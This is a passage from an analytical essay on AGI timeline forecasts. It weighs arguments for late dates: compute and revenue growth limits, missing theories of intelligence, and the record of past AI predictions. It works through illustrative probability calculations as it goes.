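| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 10% | 10 years |
| 20% | 15 years |
| 30% | 26 years |

Erdil says the exact figure isn't essential, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. The example doesn't support this, since a mild slowdown adds only a few years and his late date depends on a fairly sharp one.

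Internet companies provide a precedent for a sharp slowdown. Their revenue doubled about every year during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since then. AI revenue growth has not yet slowed this way. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from July 2026, reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months. A rate measured over six months at two companies may not last, but it is far higher than Erdil's forecast would suggest.

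Revenue also measures adoption, which can lag well behind ability. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He suggests ten years as a simple estimate for AI, or perhaps less, because AI could help organisations adopt it. With a ten-year lag, revenue might reach Erdil's threshold around 2045 even if AI could do the work by the mid-2030s.

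Erdil's other main argument, about the computing power needed to run AI workers, draws on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy to automate, while skills that evolution refined in humans are hard to reproduce. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil puts their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in longer research tasks. He expects the advantage to shrink further as AI takes on the rest of people's work.

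He therefore assumes that automating all remote work will initially take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. As a rough marker, he uses the point at which the world's AI chips match the computing power of all human brains. He estimates that each brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which puts the total at about 10^25. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips worldwide could perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, equivalent to four million brains. If current price trends continue and spending is $10 trillion a year, he expects a total of about 10^26 in 20 years.

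Again, much depends on how fast computing power grows. Erdil's figures imply that it will grow about 1.7 times a year, while Wiblin says that it has been tripling every year. If it kept tripling from the end of 2024, it would match all human brains by about 2032.

The comparison with brains may also be too demanding, because companies could use AI for the most valuable work first. Erdil acknowledges this, but points out that in early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip. This revenue per chip was close to the world's average economic output per person and hadn't risen since ChatGPT launched. He saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase before AI had automated much of the economy. There are signs of such an increase in 2026. According to Wiblin, the cost of renting an NVIDIA H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December and July, although much better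 chips were available.

### Abilities that are hard to train

Others who expect a long path emphasise what AI systems can't do. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, "slop". Wiblin reports that Karpathy thought they were "just not there" and would take another decade to make work. A series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which dominated industry discussion at the time, presented several obstacles to AI doing significant jobs, including the need for continual learning and a hundredfold improvement in reliability.

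Continual learning means getting better through experience on the job. A new employee gradually learns how an organisation works, which colleagues to ask and which mistakes to avoid. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters before releasing it, so although it can consult notes about earlier work, it doesn't build up skill in the same way.

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it needs about 99.9% reliability per step, or a tenth as many errors. A task ten times as long requires another tenfold reduction in errors for the same success rate. If each reduction takes years of engineering, a decade is a reasonable guess for how long the work will take.

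The same arithmetic explains how agents can suddenly become useful. Wiblin thinks this happened in December 2025, when more training and computing power made errors at each step rare enough that programmers could save time by delegating whole projects. The agents improved even though he saw no progress on continual learning. Two months after his own prediction, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". But he was writing about coding, and he didn't offer a new date for agents that can do other kinds of work.

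Errors also don't occur independently at each step. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with an average success rate of 50% on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company would still need people for some of the work.

Long jobs are also harder to train for. Developers can run a program or check a mathematical answer automatically and reward the model when it succeeds. But a manager may wait months to see the results of a decision and still not know whether another choice would have worked better. 80,000 Hours (2025) gives the example of medicine, where AI can already make an accurate diagnosis, but guiding a patient through six months of treatment means responding to changing needs.

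Wiblin considers this the strongest argument against an early date. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. AI systems have improved at messy, open-ended work, but Wiblin knows of no test that can show whether they are improving at it faster or slower than at coding. Without such a test, it's hard to say whether the gap will close in two years or twenty.

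Physical skill is another weakness, and Moravec's paradox gives a reason to expect it to last. This weakness directly affects forecasts of HLMI, which covers physical tasks. It matters less for remote work, but it could still slow the growth of computing power, because people or robots have to build the chip factories, power stations and data centres.

### Why computing power may grow more slowly around 2030

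The supply of chips is one limit. Companies can increase production only as fast as they can get the extremely complex machines that print chips, and Wiblin reports that the number of these machines is growing by about 20% a year. Better chip designs can add to that growth, and manufacturers can switch capacity from other products to AI, but that capacity is limited.

Money is another limit. Over the past ten years, the price of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year. If that continues and companies triple the computing power they buy each year, their spending has to grow 2.1 times a year (3 × 0.7). Wiblin puts the AI industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026. Four years of such growth would bring it to nearly $12 trillion in 2030, more than a third of annual US economic output. Investors would probably not pay that much unless AI was already doing a large share of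 the world's work.

Spending can keep rising for a while if revenue does. The data centres that companies are building in 2026 will have to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on track for more than $200 billion by the end of 2026. But new data centres also need electricity, and power stations and grid connections often take years to approve and build.

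Even forecasters with fairly short timelines expect growth in computing power to slow. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), thought the slowdown would probably start in about four years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that computing power and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly in later years, which pushes the later dates in its forecasts further out.

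The philosopher Toby Ord adds that each improvement takes far more computing power than the last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. Developers have managed this once. A second halving would take another millionfold increase, and he thinks a third would probably be out of reach. The size of the increase depends on how one fits the scaling law. With the earlier example exponents of 0.3, a hundredfold increase was enough to halve the part of the error that scaling can reduce. Progress also comes from sources other than pretraining.

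A slowdown after 2030 can greatly change a median forecast. In this illustrative example, a forecaster gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 if it hasn't already arrived. The three versions differ only in what happens after 2030.

| Yearly chance after 2030 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4% | 15% | 44% | 62% | 2043 |
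| Falls to 3% | 15% | 37% | 54% | 2048 |
| Falls to 1.5% | 15% | 27% | 37% | About 2065 |

The medians are up to 22 years apart, although the forecasts for the next four years are identical. A forecaster whose median is 2065 may therefore agree with one whose median is 2043 about what current methods could achieve by 2030.

A plausible slowdown in the growth of effective compute could cut the yearly chance of reaching AGI from 4% to 1.5%. If every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same chance of AGI, the drop would require effective compute to grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year instead of 10.7. The slower rate is close to what Cotra assumed for the years after 2025.

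Ord's forecast is earlier than his view of scaling might suggest. Wiblin reports that Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress. Ord can't rule out such AI within nine months. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed experts is a reason to spread probability over a wide range of years.

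### Could AI-assisted research make up the difference?

The main counterargument is that AI could speed up the search for better algorithms and so compensate for slower growth in computing power. Effective compute now grows 10.7-fold a year, because computing power grows about 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If growth in computing power fell to 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow about sevenfold to keep the total the same. That would mean fitting about 1.8 years of algorithmic progress, at the current rate, into each year. Such a speed-up isn't far-fetched, given METR's very rough estimate that AI development at Anthropic is already at twice its earlier pace.

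Erdil doubts that algorithms can advance so independently of hardware. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and many important improvements work only in large models. If growth in computing power slows, progress in algorithms may slow too. He also thinks AI research involves much more than writing code and reasoning about experiments, so automating it may not be much easier than automating remote work in general.

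How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work has to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up half of a project's time and AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the whole project is only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project is about nine times as fast. A doubling of the pace at one company could therefore be close to the limit, or much larger speedups could follow.

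Past AI progress partly supports Erdil's view. One AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, thanks partly to shared code. Yet the pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant over that decade, perhaps because the remaining problems were harder. Anthropic's research team has also grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. But AI with better research judgement than people might help more than extra staff and better tools have, because it could choose more useful experiments and get more out of the same chips.

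Erdil is fairly confident that computing power will hold research back. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's computing power no more than doubles. If his arguments are wrong, he puts the chance at about 50%. This implies he thinks his arguments are roughly 80% likely to be right, even though he calls them "not very strong". Ord shares some of this doubt. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says AI self-improvement might not work at all.

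Erdil does expect a broader feedback loop eventually. Once AI has automated much of the economy, the extra output can pay for more chips, factories and data, and AI progress may then become very rapid. Because this loop requires widespread automation first, it can't make that automation arrive much sooner.

Kwa (2026) reaches a much earlier date with a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. Although he chose conservative assumptions, his median for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. However, he assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate, which Erdil and Ord doubt.

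In 2025 Greenblatt estimated that, if the trend continued, AI systems would be able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He thought AI research might then start to speed up substantially, at about the time he expected growth in computing power to slow. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he later raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. That still leaves a chance of more than 70% that human researchers will be needed when growth in computing power begins to slow.

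## The case that a theory of intelligence is missing

Cotra and Erdil tried to estimate how much computing power AGI would need and how soon companies could afford it. Some researchers doubt that anyone can make such an estimate without first knowing what general intelligence consists of.

### The argument

In its simplest form, the argument has three steps:

1. Researchers have no agreed account of what general intelligence requires.
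2. Without one, nobody can measure how far today's systems are from AGI.
3. A late date therefore mostly records ignorance about the structure of intelligence. It doesn't come from a measured difficulty, and it isn't just prudence.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans set out the first two steps clearly in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024). He wrote that we have no coherent theoretical model of general intelligence, and that we don't know why people have more of it than dogs or why language models work so well. He compared AI with the Apollo programme. NASA's engineers had theories of gravity and rocketry, so they could calculate whether a rocket with a given weight, thrust and fuel load would reach the Moon. AI developers, in his comparison, can see their systems improving but don't know how far they are from general intelligence.

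Evans also thinks that surveys can't fill this gap. Averaging the guesses of many AI scientists accurately shows how uncertain they feel, but it doesn't create knowledge, just as a survey of theologians wouldn't settle the nature of God. He doesn't predict a late date, though, and when he asks whether ever larger models will reach AGI, he answers "Maybe, yes!"

The forum essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* connects missing ideas with a late date. It argues that people will create AGI by combining significant ideas about intelligence, many of which have to come one after another and some of which are probably still missing. It gives AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years, with a median of around 2075. The author admits having "almost no idea" how much more understanding is needed.

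*35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* concludes that something is missing, perhaps memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight, but its author doesn't know what. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q* criticises an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, wouldn't explain how anyone will build AGI. It complains that no one has presented a theory of how to build intelligent computers.

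Researchers who list what is missing give different lists. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites six "pillars" proposed by Steinbauer and colleagues: compositional representations, systematic generalization, causal reasoning, abstract concepts, meta-learning and continual learning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* also lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Only continual learning and some form of generalization clearly appear on both. A forecaster can't determine from either list how long each problem will take to solve, or whether one discovery would solve several of them.

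### Learning new skills efficiently

The most precise definition of intelligence in this debate comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates intelligence from skill. Developers can produce high skill at almost any known task if they build in enough knowledge or supply enough training data, so skill alone doesn't show that a system is intelligent. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified version of his formula is:

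intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples do not determine. It is zero if the best solution to the examples also solves the new cases. Priors are what the system knows about the solution before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning.

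For example, two systems might both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, starting with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.9, the first scores 2.5 and the second 0.5. The first is five times as intelligent by this measure, even though they perform the task equally well.

In the full version, Chollet defines these quantities by the length of the shortest computer programs that solve the task. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so nobody can calculate exact scores. His ARC-AGI puzzles are a practical substitute. In the original puzzles, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the test-taker must apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people may be born with: that objects persist, that some things have goals, and the basics of number and geometry.

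*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the foundation Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It says that language models that answer without extended reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Reasoning models adapt to new problems, but they work well only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and there is an exact way to check their answers. Human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in this way.

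The third version of the test therefore puts players into unfamiliar games without instructions. They have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In spring 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. Chollet said then that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores have since risen steeply.

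Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC-AGI tests may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

More importantly, the definition describes how to score a learner but not how to build a good one, so it isn't a structural theory of intelligence. Chollet writes that the brain's strategies for turning experience into skills are part of the black box researchers want to understand. He also doubts there is a single secret to find. He thinks general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks, so he describes AI as an open-ended pursuit rather than a "one-time riddle to be solved".

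If Chollet is right, researchers can measure some progress without a complete theory, which weakens the second step of the argument. But a test score doesn't show how far away AGI is. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the remaining gap "a moving target" that requires new tests as AI improves, so an AI with a perfect score on one version might have weaknesses that the version doesn't test.

### Predicting the world in an abstract form

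According to Sarma and colleagues, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a connection to the senses, the ability to plan, and world models. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. For example, a person can foresee that a glass placed on the edge of a table may fall, without having to try it.

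A language model learns by predicting the next token. A video model could learn in a similar way by predicting every pixel of the next frame, but most of those details are unpredictable and unimportant. No one can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, and a driver doesn't need to. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun therefore proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the scene rather than its pixels.

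If x is what the system has seen and y is what comes next, the method has three stages:

1. Neural networks called encoders turn x and y into lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y), which are meant to keep the important information.
2. A predictor estimates s(y) from s(x) and a variable z, which stands for things that x doesn't reveal, such as which way a car will turn.
3. Training reduces the distance between the predicted s(y) and the actual one.

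If the encoders gave every scene the same summary, the predictions would always be perfect but useless, so the training method also has to force the summaries to retain information.

To plan, the system would generate several possible sequences of actions, use the world model to predict their results, and choose the sequence whose predicted results best meet its built-in goals. For a long task, it would plan the main stages first and fill in the details later. No one has yet built a complete system of this kind that matches human abilities.

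LeCun's proposal is the closest of these accounts to a structural theory, because it names the necessary components and identifies what language models lack. But it is still a research plan, and researchers disagree about whether its diagnosis is correct. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model had developed an internal representation of the board, although it had never been given one. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a world model, at least for a small and orderly world.

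LeCun has doubts about language models, but the dates he has given are not especially late. According to Sarma and colleagues, he wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and could take much longer.

### Rules, causes and goals

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks language models lack a reliable way to apply abstract rules. He illustrated this in the 1990s with a simple task, copying a binary number. If a standard neural network of that time is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, it learns to always output 0 as the last digit, so it fails on odd numbers. A person will probably see the rule "copy the input", which works for any number.

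This is a problem of systematicity, the ability to recombine familiar parts in new ways. Anyone who understands "the dog chased the cat" can also understand "the cat chased the dog". *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers can add techniques to make neural networks behave more systematically, but that the networks' basic design doesn't guarantee this behavior.

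Marcus wants to combine neural networks, which are good at perception and learning from examples, with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to variables. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system for solving geometry problems, takes roughly this approach. A language model suggests useful extra points and lines, and a symbolic program derives what logically follows.

Language models that write and run computer code are also a combination of this kind, as Marcus pointed out in 2025. This makes his account harder to use as an argument that AGI will arrive late. Developers already have a basic version of the missing symbolic component if access to a code interpreter is enough to supply it. Nobody knows how long it will take to integrate the symbolic part much more deeply, if that turns out to be necessary.

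In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and other cognitive scientists argue more broadly that people learn quickly because they build models of what causes what. Even infants have expectations about how objects move and about other people's goals, and they can use these when they meet something new.

Lake and colleagues compare people with an AI system at Frostbite, an old video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. The AI system had played for about 924 hours and the people for two. A person can also understand a new goal immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score or staying just ahead of a friend. The AI system would have needed extensive retraining because it had learned which actions led to points.

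Causal models matter because a correlation doesn't show what will happen when someone intervenes. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but forcing the needle down won't cause one. A system that only learns which events occur together can't, in general, tell which events cause others. But language models can also learn about causes from text that describes experiments and their results, and AI agents can try things out for themselves.

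In all these accounts, present systems need too much experience to learn something new, but the proposed remedies differ. LeCun wants systems to learn abstract models from observation, Marcus wants explicit symbols and rules, and Chollet recommends building in the basic knowledge that people are born with. This disagreement supports the first step of the argument, but it also suggests that researchers have several specific ideas to test.

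### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and other cognitive scientists use a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can create human-like AI in a practical amount of time by training it on data. If they are right, scaling up current methods can never lead to AGI.

The AI-by-Learning problem is deliberately easier than building real AGI. A hypothetical engineer can use any learning method and has access to perfect examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a behaviour that would be human-like in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way somewhat more often than chance.

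The proof connects AI-by-Learning with another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, someone receives labelled examples and must work out which of two things is true: either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that a problem of this type is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

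Suppose the engineer had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the labelled examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if these were examples of human behaviour. The resulting program would beat chance if and only if a short program that predicted the labels existed, so checking whether it beat chance would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If Perfect-vs-Chance can't be solved quickly, the engineer's method can't exist either.

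"Fast" here means that the amount of work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Methods that exceed this limit soon become unusable as the input grows. If the work doubles with every extra bit of input, a 300-bit input requires about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Michael Guerzhoy objects to the assumptions about data in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The engineer can present arbitrary labels as human behaviour only if the learning method has to work for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours. Real human behaviour is much narrower than that. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and account for the fact that each learning system learns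 some patterns more easily than others.

The objection seems right, because a problem can be hard in general but manageable in the cases that matter. Chollet's example is finding the shortest route through a set of points, which is also NP-hard, yet people find nearly optimal routes through a small number of points just by looking. The proof's method would also show that machines can't learn to recognise faces, since arbitrary labels on photographs are just as hard to learn.

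Van Rooij and colleagues show that no fast method can learn everything. A successful learner needs suitable assumptions about the world, but the proof doesn't establish whether today's systems already have them.

### The bitter lesson

Historical evidence also counts against the idea that developers must first understand the structure of intelligence. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research. He found that general methods that make good use of computing power had eventually beaten systems built on researchers' own understanding of a task. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat programs designed around human strategies. Statistical speech recognition beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Go and computer vision followed the same pattern.

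This counts against building in detailed rules or knowledge, but *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* points out that computing power isn't enough by itself, because researchers still have to discover general methods that can use it. Deep learning and the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, were both such discoveries.

Sutton also thinks something important is missing. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, while an intelligent agent needs goals and has to learn from the results of its own actions. The Alberta Plan, a research programme he published with colleagues in 2022, aims to develop such agents. Yet in 2024 he gave a 25% chance that people would understand intelligence by 2030, although it isn't clear whether he meant they could also build AGI by then.

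Marcus is more sceptical about near-term AGI, but his date isn't necessarily in the 2040s either. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) compares two forecasts by the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2026, Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, defining it as a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity to produce a theory like general relativity. A few months later, he expected it in 2030, give or take a year. Marcus shares the January definition, prefers the January forecast and writes that AGI won't arrive this decade. That forecast implies 2031 to 2036, well before the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

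### From missing ideas to a late date

Technologies can also work before anyone has a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Human intelligence itself evolved without a theory to guide the process.

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* accepts that tinkering can sometimes succeed, as when animal breeders get results without knowing much about genetics. But breeders start with animals that evolution has refined over millions of years, while AI developers have nothing comparable to start from. One possible reply is that developers do have an enormous record of human thought to train their systems on. The alchemists are a better warning about working without a theory. They experimented for centuries without finding a way to turn lead into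 gold, because they didn't know that chemical reactions can't change one element into another.

A missing theory makes the date of AGI uncertain in both directions. Several discoveries may still be necessary, or developers may reach AGI before anyone can explain why their methods work. A forecaster with a late median would also have to believe that the necessary ideas will come slowly.

The essay suggests modelling this with Erlang distributions, which describe how long a given number of random events take to happen one after another. Suppose, for example, that each missing idea takes ten years to find on average.

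| Missing ideas | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 years |
| 2 | 17 years |
| 3 | 27 years |
| 4 | 37 years |
| 5 | 47 years |

If a forecaster thinks each of these numbers is equally likely, the combined forecast gives a 10% chance of AGI within 5 years, 50% within about 26 years and 90% within about 61 years. A forecaster with no idea whether one or five discoveries are missing can therefore reasonably end up with a date around 2050. The combined forecast is similar to the median answers in the 2023 ESPAI survey, which were 5, 20 and 50 years. Other kinds of uncertainty can produce a forecast of the same shape, so the similarity doesn't show that respondents were thinking about missing ideas.

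However, these estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each idea takes ten years. If each takes five, all the waiting times halve and the combined median is only 13 years away.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses history to estimate how long the next major discovery will take. He applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in another nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which suggests 16 more years for a discovery as important as that one. The rule also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be only about three years in the first case and five in the second. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should therefore still take an early date seriously.

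Under Lindy's Law, if the last advance came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than another x years is T / (T + x). This gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another transformer-sized advance, and a 25% chance of waiting more than 48 years for another advance as large as deep learning. The resulting forecast is very wide, with median dates for the discovery itself of 2035 for a transformer-sized advance and 2042 for one as large as deep learning.

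Alexander thinks the wait will probably be shorter than this because there are now so many AI researchers and AI will increasingly help them. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, however, suggests that many new researchers work on scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas, so the amount of original thinking about intelligence may have grown much more slowly than the field. Extra people also may not help much when one idea depends on another. Sarma and colleagues describe an even more sceptical view, that current AI systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors.

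After discovering a new method, developers would still have to make it work. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that most of this time went on scaling up, and that companies could now give a new method enormous computing power almost immediately. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1*, an essay on how suddenly such a method could lead to very powerful AI, is less optimistic. The commenter writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet it took many years of research and development to get from there to today's systems.

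### Two routes to AGI

A simple calculation shows how doubts about current methods affect the median. Suppose there is a 40% chance that current methods will reach AGI by 2035. If they don't, AGI requires a breakthrough, which has a 2% chance of happening each year from 2027. For simplicity, the breakthrough leads to AGI immediately. From 2035 onwards, the total probability after n years of searching is:

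P = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.98^n)

By the end of 2035, n is 9 and the chance of a breakthrough is about 17%. P is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.17, or about 50%, so the median is 2035. If the chance that current methods are enough falls from 40% to 20%, P for 2035 falls to 33% and the median moves to about 2050.

The two forecasters in this example disagree only a little. Both think current methods will probably fail, and their probabilities for 2035 differ by only 17 percentage points. But their medians are 15 years apart, because once current methods have either succeeded or failed, the probability rises by little more than one percentage point a year.

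Changing the yearly chance of a breakthrough has an even larger effect:

| Chance that current methods reach AGI by 2035 | Median with a 1% yearly chance of a breakthrough | With 2% | With 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2045 | 2035 | 2035 or earlier |
| 20% | 2073 | 2050 | 2036 |
| 0% | 2095 | 2061 | 2040 |

Even a forecaster who is certain that current methods will fail gets a median of 2040 if breakthroughs are fairly likely, while one who gives current methods a 40% chance can get 2045 if breakthroughs are rare. We therefore can't infer from a late median how strongly a forecaster believes that a theory is missing. The median depends at least as much on the yearly chance of a breakthrough, which is especially hard to estimate when nobody knows what the breakthrough would be.

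One of the main disputes about current methods is whether their success at one task after another means they will soon succeed at truly novel tasks too. Many people who expect AGI soon infer that it does, but *Do confident short timelines make sense?* questions that inference. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at models whose training costs $10 billion or more. The case that scaling has left out something essential will be weaker if these models can handle unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks with many steps, and stronger if they remain unreliable despite the extra computing power.

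## The case for caution from past predictions and base rates

Some forecasters give late dates without claiming to know what will hold AI back. They point out that people have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, that every predicted date so far has passed without it, and that ambitious technologies often take generations.

### What caution can mean

"Caution" about AGI dates can mean three things. One is discounting a trend because nobody understands what drives it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress that comes from steady work and money, which they call "grind", from progress that requires new insights. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Forecasters who extrapolate computing power treat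 AGI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala accept such forecasts only if the forecaster can show that AGI needs no new insights.

This kind of caution is reasonable, but it widens a forecast more than it delays it, since a trend that nobody understands could speed up as well as stall. In Astral Codex Ten, for example, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He leaves the remaining 25% for later years mainly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and because some smart people expect slow progress. These doubts give his forecast a long tail, but the median is still 2034. To get a median of 2050, a forecaster needs a reason to think that progress probably will stall, not just that it might.

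Researchers may also give cautious forecasts to protect their reputations. A researcher who privately expects AGI in 2032 might say 2045 in public, because nobody can prove that date wrong for a long time. The public date would then reflect the researcher's incentives rather than evidence about the technology.

Finally, caution in planning favours preparing for early dates. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11, which governments plan for even if they think such events unlikely. The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI before 2040. If safeguards take ten years to build, a government that accepts those answers has to start before 2030 to be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

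Safe planning therefore can't justify a late forecast or an early one, because it concerns what to do about probabilities one already has. Someone whose median forecast is 2050 can, without contradiction, prepare for AGI arriving in 2030 and also save for retirement.

### The record of past predictions

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began as a field, thought a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstract concepts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the Dartmouth forecast and four other well-known claims. When Armstrong announced the paper, the lessons he listed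 included that experts are generally overconfident and that all types of predictions need more uncertainty.

Famous predictions aren't a fair sample of what researchers believed, though. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but few people remember their answers.

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a larger collection of 95 dated predictions, made from 1950 onwards. They reduced each one to a single year and counted how far ahead it was. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that expertise seemed to add nothing, perhaps because AI forecasters almost never get the feedback people need to improve.

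The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be wrong. According to Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, they had misread a spreadsheet column. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again:

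| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The old joke that AI is always twenty years away fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than other AI researchers, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. The 15 failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they first appear, because only predictions with fairly close dates could have failed by 2012. Anyone who had predicted 2040 is left out of that count.

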